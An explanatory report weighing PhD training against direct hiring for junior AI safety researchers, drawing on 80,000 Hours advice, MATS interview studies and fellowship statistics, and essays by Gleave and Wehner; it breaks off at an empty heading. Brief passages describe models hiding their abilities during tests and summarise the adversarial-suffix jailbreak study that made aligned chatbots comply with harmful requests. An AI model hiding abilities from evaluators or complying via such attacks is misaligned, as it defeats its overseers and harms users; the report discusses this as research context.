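# Training Junior AI Safety Researchers: PhD Mentorship or Direct Hiring

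## What are the two routes into AI safety research?

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it deals with misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and much of the worry is about systems more capable than today's. *AI safety technical research*, a career review by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, places most of the field somewhere between experiment and theory. Experimenters test existing models for dangerous abilities, study a network's inner workings to learn why it behaves as it does (interpretability), or design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them (control). Theorists reason about systems that don't exist yet, often by proving theorems.

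Four kinds of employer pay people to do AI safety research. Large AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have safety teams. Non-profits include METR, which assesses whether the most advanced models could cause catastrophes, and Redwood Research, which works on control. The British government runs the AI Security Institute. Universities house smaller groups, such as Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. In this report, "safety organisation" means a company team, non-profit or government institute whose main work is AI safety research. It excludes university groups because they train people mostly through PhDs.

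80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on the technical side of existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% range from 76 to 536. The field has grown quickly since, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors. Hiring managers, research leads and funders described this shortage of supervision in 23 interviews in late 2025 with MATS, a non-profit that trains safety researchers. A newcomer therefore has to work out where to learn research when the people best placed to teach it have little time.

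### A PhD, a job or a fellowship

A PhD is a research degree, but in machine learning (ML) it resembles a junior job. A professor takes on the student and supervises the work. The student produces research in return for a modest income from the university, a scholarship or the professor's grants. The thesis is commonly a set of papers with an introduction, and the student has usually submitted most of those papers to conferences, where other researchers review them.

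On the PhD route, a student does a PhD, on safety or another AI topic, before joining a safety organisation. The length of a PhD depends on the country. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who began a PhD in Germany and quit, gives a range of three to seven years, while 80,000 Hours gives four to six. Students' freedom also varies. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) describes three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, during which a student with a hands-off supervisor can work on almost anything. But a professor with a grant for a particular project may hire a student to carry it out. In many well-run groups, newcomers first assist an older student or a postdoctoral researcher, and run their own projects later.

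Direct hiring skips the PhD. A safety organisation employs a beginner in research, often already a good programmer, who learns on the job. The newcomer has a salary and a manager, and usually works on questions chosen by someone more senior. 80,000 Hours reports two rough hiring tests. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major ML library or fix a very serious bug in one. Neither test requires a degree, though both are some years old and predate the AI tools that now do much routine coding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research, was open in 2023 to people with no research background.

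A fellowship is a mentored research programme that lasts months and often leads to a job or a PhD. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* advertises a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley or London, with the option to apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. For the autumn 2026 intake, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. Employers use such programmes to watch candidates at work before hiring them.

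People also combine these stages. Gleave and colleagues think that a year or two of engineering work can be a good start even for someone who intends to do a PhD, partly because companies teach engineering faster than universities do. A PhD student can also spend a summer interning on a company's safety team. The two routes differ in where a person does most of their learning and in whose time it takes.

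### Research leads and research contributors

Whether a PhD is worth the time depends on the job that follows. Most writers on the subject use a distinction from Rohin Shah, who has since led safety research at Google DeepMind. His *FAQ* (Shah, 2021), a page of career advice for alignment researchers, distinguishes research leads from research helpers, whom later writers call research contributors. Leads generate and select research ideas and direct projects, while contributors mainly carry out projects that a lead has chosen.

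Suppose a team wants to know whether a model hides its abilities during tests. The lead decides that the question is worth six months of work, sketches the first experiments and, if the results are unclear, decides whether to continue. The contributor builds the test environment, runs the models and finds out why some runs crashed. Contributors need to be very good at programming and software engineering. Leads need to be competent at both, but their distinguishing skill is research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and projects are worth pursuing.

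The case for a PhD is much stronger for leads. Shah observed that they typically had a PhD in AI or a related subject, though several did not, and that moves from helper to lead were fairly uncommon. 80,000 Hours likewise writes that the vast majority of leads have PhDs, and calls the degree "practically the default" for anyone who wants to become a lead. It explains that a PhD gives students practice in setting a research agenda as well as carrying it out.

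The headcount may overstate how much a PhD helps someone become a lead. Many of today's leads chose their training when safety organisations had few junior jobs, so PhDs would be common among them even if the degree had taught them nothing special. Universities also select people who were already promising. The barrier that Shah described may also have become lower. 80,000 Hours notes that the distinction between contributors and leads has become less clear at some large AI companies, and it lists promotion from contributor as a real way to become a lead. If such promotions are now common, direct hiring can produce leads too, and the PhD loses its main advantage.

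A beginner who wants to do theoretical work may not have the option of being hired directly. Shah found few jobs outside ARC for contributors to conceptual research. 80,000 Hours mentions some at AI companies but thinks most are probably in universities, where PhD students fill them.

### The proposal and the rival view

The proposal is that a beginner who wants to work on AI safety should do a PhD on any AI topic with the best research mentor who will take them, then move to a safety organisation. It assumes that research skill carries over from one AI topic to another and that good mentorship is worth the years spent before the move. The advantage for the field is that the professor need not be one of the few experienced safety researchers.

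By allowing "any AI topic", the proposal goes further than most defenders of the PhD do. Under the proposal, a student choosing between an excellent supervisor in machine translation and a mediocre one in interpretability should choose machine translation. 80,000 Hours would have the student weigh the mentor and the topic together, and holds that a topic useful for safety is probably better, all else being equal. Gleave and colleagues put great weight on the quality of the people around a student, but they warn that a PhD will by default do very little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. They recommend that aspiring contributors work as research engineers on a great team instead of doing a PhD.

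The rival view is that the same beginner should apply at once to safety organisations and the fellowships that feed into them, learn research by doing it there, and do a PhD only if those applications fail or their chosen career requires one. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* comes close to this position. It argues that employers in ML and AI safety look for evidence of good work and care little about credentials, and notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. But it also concedes that professors need a PhD, that a visa problem can make a stable university post the sensible choice, and that a PhD gives students the freedom to try their own ideas and watch them fail, which is how they build research taste.

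The two camps overlap more than their titles suggest. Gleave and colleagues recommend jobs to people who want to be contributors, and their critic accepts a PhD for someone whom no safety organisation will hire. They disagree about beginners who hope to become leads and could get either a PhD place or a job. There may be few such beginners, because safety organisations are selective. But the disagreement also matters to career advisers and funders, who influence how many beginners pursue each route, and to managers, who decide how many to take on.

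### How the standard advice changed

80,000 Hours gave simpler guidance before 2023, when it described a machine learning PhD at a good university as the usual first step into technical safety research. People could enter without one, but 80,000 Hours expected academic centres and DeepMind, which together offered a large share of the best positions, to want a PhD for research roles. It thought only people who preferred engineering could comfortably do without the degree, by taking a master's or training in industry. There were already exceptions, such as Daniel Ziegler, who left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview and got a job at OpenAI.

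80,000 Hours dropped the general recommendation in a new review published in June 2023. Following the split between leads and contributors, it advised that some technical roles would require a PhD and many would not. For contributors to experimental work, it considered a job as a software or ML engineer often better preparation. 80,000 Hours also addressed the increasingly pressing objection that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, might arrive before a student had much time to use the training. It replied that the choice should depend little on timelines (a person's probability distribution over when such AI arrives), because a good fit between person and role matters more and because a well-supervised student does useful work while training.

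Shah and Gleave both reviewed the 80,000 Hours text before publication, and much of it is based on a guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, who also helped directly. 80,000 Hours, Shah and Gleave all treat the PhD as the usual training for leads, but because of this overlap, their agreement is closer to one shared opinion than three separate ones.

Meanwhile, opinion among beginners had turned against the PhD. Gleave, who heads the safety non-profit FAR AI, recalled that people in the field were often surprised to hear about Gleave's own PhD, and shocked to hear that it was going well. Gleave wrote the 2024 essay in response, believing that too many people who wanted to become leads were choosing independent research or engineering jobs, which trained them worse. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* came later and recommends Gleave's essay to readers who want the other side. It reports that many students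 still planned on a PhD, some of them only because it was the next thing that universities offered.

In 2026, the advice from 80,000 Hours differs between its older and newer material. Its career review, last marked as updated in 2024, keeps the 2023 passage on PhDs almost word for word, including the default for leads and the claim that timelines should not much affect the choice. The organisation has since narrowed its strategy to focus on risks from AI, and its newer material emphasises speed far more. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, co-founder Benjamin Todd described how to move into work on AI risk within months. His steps, which do not include a PhD, are a crash course of reading, choosing a path, a great deal of networking, applying broadly to jobs and fellowships, and completing a portfolio project to show employers.

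Todd also cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI research and development has a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. A student who started a PhD in autumn 2026 and took four to six years would finish between 2030 and 2032. But Todd did not tell everyone to plan for the earliest date. The interview's three scenarios range from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau of several decades, and a new graduate has less reason than a senior official to plan for the shortest, because the graduate has little influence yet. The months-long plan is meant for people in operations, communications and policy as well as researchers, so it does not replace 80,000 Hours' advice to future research leads. A PhD is still the default for them, based on an argument written in 2023, when 80,000 Hours called it plausible that transformative AI would arrive by the end of the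 2030s.

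## Why can't safety organisations take on more beginners?

A safety organisation that hires a beginner has to supervise them as well as pay them. Someone has to find a project of the right size, read the code, notice when an experiment won't answer the question, and explain why. Usually only an experienced researcher can do this, and it leaves that researcher less time for their own work. The shortage of supervision that employers described to MATS therefore persists even where organisations have the money to hire more people.

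Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week for supervision, a beginner needs five of them, and an experienced hire needs one. The researcher can take on two beginners or ten experienced people. An organisation in this position will hold out for experienced people, even at much higher salaries, because supervision is scarcer than money. The beginners it turns away need a year or two of close supervision to become the experienced people it wants. If every organisation does the same, beginners can't get that supervision anywhere in the field, and few of them will ever be able to supervise others.

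Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, described a similar calculation in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026. He said that once an organisation is growing fast, the main question about a candidate is whether they are good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others. Hiring managers had told MATS that they had the money and a clear need, but that applicants fell short of their standard.

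Kidd also said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 reports and believed that one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. These numbers seem to contradict the claim that a senior researcher can supervise only a few people, but such large teams probably work only because their members already need little help, which is the kind of hiring that employers described to MATS. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* puts the minimum mentoring most people need to develop research taste at an hour every other week. For 18 people, that is nine hours a week, which is heavy but possible, and it leaves the manager little time to rescue anyone's project.

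### What employers told MATS

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of interviews. For the first, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of 2024. They spoke to each person for between half an hour and two hours, and promised everyone anonymity. They wanted to check a common claim that AI safety was short of research leadership above all else, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than a vision for research.

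The study sorted researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of experimental work, as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris have done. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each result, usually to advance an existing agenda. The study's main example is Ethan Perez. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects. These types only partly match Shah's distinction between leads and contributors. A connector is a kind of research lead, but an iterator may start as a contributor and develop the taste to lead after running enough experiments.

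The table shows which types each kind of employer or funder wanted.

| Employer or funder | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | ML engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

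Company teams had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators to clear it. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's idea and had little need for a second. As they approached 20 staff, they began to need managers. Academics also mainly wanted iterators, but they valued connectors more than the other two groups did.

In discussion after publication, the study's researchers added that many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." They also said that one new manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the study had underrated managers, who were the most important hire for Anthropic's team because management capacity was likely to limit its growth. Organisations therefore wanted many more iterators, but much of that demand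 depended on first finding people to manage them.

For the second study, John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 interviews in late 2025, mostly with team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. This time the central finding was the shortage of supervisors. Technical employers still strongly preferred iterators, although most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

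Neither study shows how common any of these views is. MATS chose the organisations, and in the second study one person conducted every interview and wrote up overall impressions without counting answers. Both studies also relied heavily on existing employers. One reader of the first study pointed out that asking current organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors often start new organisations, and interviews with existing employers leave out organisations that don't exist yet.

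MATS also benefits if funders believe that employers lack the time to train beginners and help them get references, because it does both. But people outside MATS had described the same shortage earlier. In Chris Leong's *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021), an anonymous interviewee said that few people could both do alignment research and manage others, as the head of a university laboratory does, and that these skills took time to develop.

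### How many people compete for a place

Public counts of applicants for safety jobs are scarce, so fellowships give a better measure of the competition. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. A language model screened out about a tenth, and a second round of automated scoring removed most of the rest, leaving 804 who could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would consider taking, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

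Adding mentors to a training programme doesn't add places in proportion. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's programme as MATS's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reported 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Completed applications rose from 1,454 to 2,210 over the same year, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Applications grew by about 52% and mentors by 75%, but fellows by only 22%, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2. Some of this fall may reflect joint supervision, since fellows can also join research groups such as Anthropic's alignment science team.

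Other schemes also have few places compared with this number of applicants. The pilot of Anthropic's fellowship had 10 to 15 places, each lasting six months. A residency run with the MATS team takes up to 30 people a year. MATS added an autumn programme in 2026 to expand capacity, bringing its fellowships to three a year.

A 5.7% offer rate somewhat overstates how hard it is to get in eventually, because people can apply again. In MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants for summer 2026 and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved in the meantime, or the stronger ones may have been more willing to try again. A fellowship is only a step towards a job, though. Cognitive Revolution's interview with Kidd reports that Anthropic's alignment science team is tripling in size each year and FAR AI is doubling, but beginners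 struggle to get in because those teams look for people who already have research experience.

### Why employers rely on people they trust

An employer short of supervisors needs to know how much help a candidate will require. A published paper is weak evidence of this, because only someone who worked with the candidate can tell who had the idea or who rescued the project when it went wrong. The employers in the second MATS study therefore gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or publications.

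The referee's reputation matters as much as the praise. If a safety researcher has recommended several people to the same employer, the employer can check how those recommendations turned out. It has no such record for an unfamiliar professor, and one interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is a problem for the PhD proposal, because a professor may train a student superbly and still be unable to give a reference that a safety organisation trusts. The student would need to meet safety researchers some other way, perhaps through an internship or a joint paper.

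MATS also chooses people partly by recommendation. It selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, an arrangement it calls a "chain of trust". Applicants can name up to two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at a safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. For referees from academic AI research, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. These gaps exaggerate the effect of the reference itself, because many of the people without referees had dropped out before reaching that part of the application.

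It is less clear whether such references identify better researchers. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from an earlier programme whose mentors had rated their work. Those with a referee at a safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the others averaged 7.31. Once the analysis controlled for reviewers' scores of the applications, the referee's employer did not help predict the mentors' ratings. The sample is small and includes only people MATS had admitted. The comparison also ignores what the referees wrote, so a detailed letter from a trusted colleague could still be informative.

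Employers have few better measures to use. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings in three programmes. All the information it had recorded about applicants together accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a timed coding test predicted admission well but had almost no relation to how well fellows then did. This is partly because programmes that admit only high scorers are left with small differences in scores, which predict little. But an employer choosing among similarly strong applicants faces the same problem.

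Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

### Other reasons for turning beginners away

Scarce supervision is the best-supported explanation, but some organisations would turn beginners away even with more supervisors. In the second MATS study, a few large, established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them. Training applicants better would not create jobs there. At AI companies, many jobs that involve building safety measures into products also go to existing engineers, who already know the company's systems.

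The 2021 interviews suggest several more explanations. Leong didn't choose the interviewees at random and hesitated to contact very senior people, so the interviews are more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of opinion. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers to the field, suggested asking the major organisations why they weren't twice as big, and suspected that money wasn't the reason. Hepburn thought reviewers worried more about making a bad hire than about missing a good one, partly because they have to justify the people they choose. Nobody finds out how well a rejected candidate would have done, whereas a bad hire is visible. A bad hire does more harm when supervision is scarce, but reviewers would have this bias even if supervision were plentiful.

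Hepburn also described people who were capable but "unassessably so". They may have read and thought about AI safety for years but have nothing to put on an application. The usual remedy is an undergraduate degree, a master's in machine learning and then a PhD. Someone who narrowly misses a prestigious place at one stage finds the next stage harder to reach. The person ranked 53rd for 50 places may be almost as good as those just above them, but leaves with much less to show. For these applicants, part of the value of a PhD is the record it gives employers to inspect, whether or not they needed the training.

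Narrow research agendas also limit how many beginners organisations can take on. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Leong that none of the existing organisations could grow rapidly. MIRI's research focus was narrow, and Hubinger thought that a comprehensive agenda made any organisation harder to scale. The same applies to the small organisations in the first MATS study, since a group that exists to test one person's idea can use only people who want to work on it. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that non-profits such as Redwood and METR often have a preset agenda and fairly junior staff, who may not be able to mentor well.

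In 2024, yams and colleagues found that organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money. The employers Kidd described in 2026 had money but lacked suitable candidates.

The PhD route helps with only some of these problems. It brings in supervisors from outside the field and gives employers more evidence about a candidate. But it doesn't change headcount rules, and a graduate with firm research interests may fit a narrow agenda less well than a beginner would.

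### Aren't plenty of researchers willing to mentor?

The shortage of mentors looks doubtful given how many people volunteer. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor at MATS, which ran the programme with 57. Mentoring a fellow may take as little as half an hour a week, and many researchers seem glad to give that much. If so, the field can train more beginners than its employers suggest.

Hubinger's experience, described in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, shows that mentors who give each beginner more time can take on fewer people. Hubinger took on 14 people from an introductory course, while a partner organisation handled interviews and logistics. In the first stage, participants worked through readings and studied an existing piece of research, and each had a half-hour call every week. In the second stage, they attempted an open research problem and the calls lasted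 an hour. Hubinger halved the number of participants for this stage, which kept the total at seven hours of calls a week.

Brief calls also add up to much less time than long-term supervision. Half an hour a week over a 12-week fellowship comes to six hours. An hour every other week, the minimum suggested for learning research taste, comes to about 100 hours over a four-year PhD. A PhD supervisor can also watch a student choose several projects and see how those choices turn out, which isn't possible in a single summer. An organisation that hires a beginner has to find someone who will commit to several years of supervision, which fellowship mentors don't promise.

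A fellow who wins a 12-month extension and keeps the same half-hour weekly call would receive another 26 hours of mentoring. Support staff can also take on some of the work. In its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS employed research managers to help fellows and mentors with their projects, and the median mentor reported accomplishing 10% more as a result. Volunteers can therefore give many more beginners a first few months of research, but they provide much less of the supervision needed in the years afterwards. Beginners have to get that from a PhD supervisor or a manager at work.

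## What does a PhD teach that a junior job does not, and the reverse?

A PhD and a junior job at a safety organisation can both provide years of supervision, but they usually teach different skills. Adam Gleave argued in March 2024 that PhD students learn to generate and judge research ideas, while junior employees mostly learn to carry out ideas someone else has chosen. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* (December 2025), Jan Wehner agrees that a PhD can build research taste, but he thinks the process is often slow, bad for students' health and remote from the problems AI companies face.

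Both men write largely from experience. Gleave enjoyed his PhD at Berkeley. Wehner was a PhD candidate at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. According to his staff page at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (*Jan Wehner*), he published work on language model safety and interpretability in venues including NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. But he left the PhD because he was unhappy, felt unproductive and no longer believed his work had an impact. He calls his arguments "somewhat hot takes" and is less sure they apply outside Germany.

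### How a mentor teaches judgement

Gleave's argument depends on how often a beginner finds out whether an idea was any good. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone who learned only from finished experiments would get feedback on about eight ideas in four years. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away whether an idea is promising. A student who proposes one idea a week to a mentor gets feedback on about 200 in the same four years, and avoids spending six months on each bad one.

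When a mentor judges a student's project idea, the reasons matter as much as the verdict. For example, a student might propose training a small model to detect when a larger one is lying. The mentor might object that nobody can label the training examples reliably, because nobody knows when the larger model is lying. The same objection applies to many other projects, so the student can check for it before proposing the next one.

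A mentor's verdict is only a prediction, and a mentor with poor judgement will teach poor judgement. Gleave therefore advises students to study the thinking of as many good researchers as possible, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. These people will sometimes disagree, and Gleave thinks a student who starts to disagree with the supervisor too is on the way to becoming a research lead. Students can also check everyone's predictions against how their own projects turn out, but this takes longer.

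A manager could teach the same skill by discussing a junior employee's ideas every week, but Gleave claims that managers have less reason to do so than professors. Companies often set research agendas from the top, which gives juniors little chance to explore their own ideas. A professor's reputation depends partly on what students achieve, so the professor wants them to publish as first authors and get good research jobs.

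Gleave also suggests that a new student first get better at carrying out research, with frequent feedback from someone who has time to give it, such as a junior professor or a postdoc. At this stage the student can work on other people's ideas, while keeping a list of their own and expanding the best into proposals of one or two pages. Safety researchers can comment on whether a proposal would reduce risk, and other AI researchers on whether it is feasible. After a year or two, the student would switch to testing the best of these ideas, and later try to develop a research agenda. Gleave thinks three to five years is long enough to attempt two or more ambitious, risky agendas.

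PhD students also have to write papers that persuade reviewers who may not care about AI safety. Gleave considers this useful training, because research leads need other machine learning researchers to notice their work and take safety seriously. An employee whose results circulate only within the company gets less practice persuading outsiders.

### What people learn outside a PhD

Gleave recommends jobs to future research contributors because jobs give them engineering practice. A research engineer on a strong team spends most of the week building and running experiments, can copy the habits of skilled colleagues, and learns some basic research skills. Gleave thinks research engineers rarely become leads this way because they get too little practice at choosing projects, even if they become good at completing them.

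Replies to his essay described jobs that offer more than this. One commenter had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after teaching themselves machine learning and publishing papers with little mentoring. At OpenAI, a manager mentored them directly, and they sought advice from many other researchers and spent substantial time on their own research directions. The commenter warned that the case was unusual, but it shows that a company can provide the conditions Gleave associates with a PhD, at least for someone who arrives with published work.

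Employers also differ in how much they teach. Another commenter thought that five years as a research engineer was at least as good as most PhDs for learning research, but had a vague sense that engineers at DeepMind learned less than those at OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who knew Google and DeepMind through friends doubted that the companies' incentives suited training researchers from scratch. These are impressions from 2024, some of them second-hand, and they are weak evidence about any particular team in 2026. A beginner with a job offer would learn more by asking the team's junior members how many of their own ideas they have tested in the past year.

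Gleave rates independent research lower than either route for most people. An independent researcher has complete freedom but usually works alone, which is bad for motivation, and has no mentor to reject weak ideas early. Occasional comments on a document don't make up for this. These drawbacks matter less in parts of interpretability, where a researcher can test an idea quickly. They matter much more where each experiment takes months, or where the work is theoretical and experiments can't reveal mistakes.

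A research assistant job in a university group falls between a junior job and a PhD. Assistants mostly carry out other people's ideas, as company engineers do. But the job helps people who want to do a PhD later, because professors usually design their projects to be publishable and can write assistants strong recommendations.

### The case against learning in a PhD

Wehner argues in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* that people learn best from quick feedback, which PhD students often don't get. A project takes months or years, and the student finds out only long afterwards whether a conference will accept the paper or anyone will use the result. Many students work alone and meet their supervisor perhaps once a week. The supervisor may have many students on different topics and may not be an expert in each student's topic. Employees at a company or non-profit usually see their manager more often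 and have a team to learn from.

Gleave and Wehner are partly counting different things. A student can get a useful verdict on an idea every week and still wait a year for reviewers to judge the finished paper. So Gleave's 200 verdicts are compatible with Wehner's slow projects if the supervisor uses the weekly meeting to discuss new ideas and knows the area well enough to judge them. If the supervisor is distracted, or the two spend the whole meeting fixing the current experiment, the student loses most of the advantage Gleave describes.

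Wehner's second objection is that academics don't know which problems matter most. A company's staff learn immediately when a new model has a safety problem. They also know what evidence would convince the people in charge, and they can deploy a solution themselves. An academic may invent a problem, become convinced that it is important and spend years on it. Wehner believes that only a few academic papers have much effect on the world. He gives no figures for this, and he accepts that fundamental research may be valuable long before anyone applies it.

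The incentive to publish makes this worse. In Wehner's experience, academics often ask whether a proposed project would make a popular paper before they ask whether it would make AI safer. Professors need grants, which committees award for prestigious publications and approved topics, so many researchers crowd into fashionable areas. Gleave largely agrees that academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact. He recommends that students spend time with safety researchers through workshops, shared offices and internships. Wehner similarly warns against doing a PhD far from other safety researchers or from the people who might use the work.

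Wehner and Gleave both care more about the mentor than the institution. Wehner writes that having a great mentor matters more than the other differences between a PhD and a job. Gleave thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Both tell applicants to question a professor's current students before accepting a place. They disagree about which route a beginner should expect to be better before knowing who the mentor will be.

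### Do PhDs teach good research methods?

The harshest reply to Gleave's essay was that many PhDs train people to do research badly. The critic said some students learn poor methods of inference, write to sound clever instead of to explain, and fight over who owns an idea. Some also face incentives to commit fraud. The critic thought almost any other job would prepare students better for research, unless they could find an honest supervisor who did clear, high-quality work.

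Gleave agreed that such groups exist and that students should avoid them entirely. But he thought even an ordinary PhD teaches several habits that he often found missing from AI safety research. If a new training method reduces a model's harmful answers from 10% to 7%, a careful researcher compares it with a baseline, a simpler method such as adding an instruction to the prompt. If the instruction also reduces the figure to 7%, the new method may be unnecessary. The researcher then repeats the training with different random seeds, the numbers that control its random steps, in case the first result was luck, and reports a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

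Students can learn these habits from classes, other students, postdocs and reviewers, so they don't need a superb supervisor. Gleave saw many people with flawed supervisors become good researchers, though he conceded that universities may have admitted people who would have done well anywhere. He also noticed the missing baselines and seeds in work by people who had neither done a PhD nor been closely mentored by an experienced researcher. An employer that provides such mentoring, or a colleague who insists on repeated runs, could presumably teach the same habits in much less time than a PhD takes.

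Another critic, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, agreed that PhDs teach students to choose research but estimated that this usually takes up less than 1% of their working time. The figure is a guess from another field, and it weakens Gleave's argument less than it first appears to, because 1% of four years' full-time work is about 80 hours, enough for 200 conversations of 24 minutes each. The critic also said that most supervisors are too stressed to spend much time training students. This is a more serious objection to Gleave's argument, because it suggests that those conversations may not happen.

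Commenters also disagreed about where most future alignment researchers will train. One argued that for the next few years only universities could produce good researchers in large numbers, and called MATS impressive but tiny. Another was willing to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities, and expected them to be just as good. Neither gave numbers, and they didn't agree on terms for a bet. The first commenter also worried that professors willing to supervise safety PhDs were leaving for companies. Each departure reduces the number of PhD places but may add a mentor for researchers hired directly.

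### Computing power and access to models

PhD students usually have far less computing power than company researchers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI experiments) at once. In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, found none from universities.

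Students may also lack access to the models they most want to study. They can usually query a closed model, but they don't have the "white-box" access needed to inspect or change its internal workings. Before a model is released, outsiders may have no access at all. Company staff can compare versions from different stages of training, examine a problem before release, and test whether a proposed fix works on the affected model.

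Wehner told a reader of *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* that the shortage of computing power in academia is "a medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, but someone with a larger budget then has to like the idea enough to try it at scale. Interpretability, benchmarks, theory and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) need less computing power than training a frontier model. Academic groups can also afford to query the most advanced models or do small amounts of extra training on them. Even so, Wehner regularly dropped ideas for experiments because he didn't think he had enough computing power.

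*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations, but the study found no strong correlation between computing power and whether the work came from a university or a company. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports that more computing power did not guarantee greater scholarly impact among papers from leading language-processing conferences.

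These results suggest that a student with modest resources can still write papers that other researchers value, but they don't show that academics can do without more GPUs. Studies of published papers leave out the experiments that students like Wehner never ran and the work that companies kept secret. Citations also measure interest among researchers, and a company may ignore a much-cited safety method.

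A shortage of compute may affect PhD students' judgement as well as their results. A student who can test ideas only on small models learns which ideas work at that scale, and some of those will fail on larger models. An employee at an AI company can see those failures directly. But a student who can run only a few experiments has good reason to think hard about which ones to choose.

### Safety research that students have done

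*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) is a well-known example of what PhD students can do with models whose weights are public. Andy Zou was a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University when he and his colleagues wrote it. They used their access to the weights of small open models to search for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, whose internal workings the researchers couldn't see. They found a weakness in the most advanced products of the time without needing the resources to build one.

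Collin Burns was a PhD student at Berkeley when he led *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which tested whether researchers could find out what a model internally represents as true, even if its answers are false. Burns and his colleagues looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation. They didn't need human labels saying which statements were true. Across six models, the method answered yes-or-no questions somewhat more accurately, on average, than the models did when asked directly.

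Burns then moved to OpenAI and led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which examined how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. The team used small models in place of human supervisors and trained much stronger ones, including GPT-4, on the small models' imperfect answers. The stronger models usually outperformed their supervisors. Burns had already led an original project at a university, but this one depended on OpenAI's resources, since very few academics could have trained GPT-4 in this way.

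These successes are not typical of PhD research, and Wehner may well be right that most papers go nowhere. But a student can do useful work without producing a famous result. Wehner and several co-authors wrote a survey of representation engineering, a way of controlling a model by changing its internal activity, that set out the method's problems and opportunities for other researchers. When PhD students do safety research, the field gets some benefit before they graduate. This doesn't settle whether research on an unrelated topic is also worth the time.

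### Who chooses the topic?

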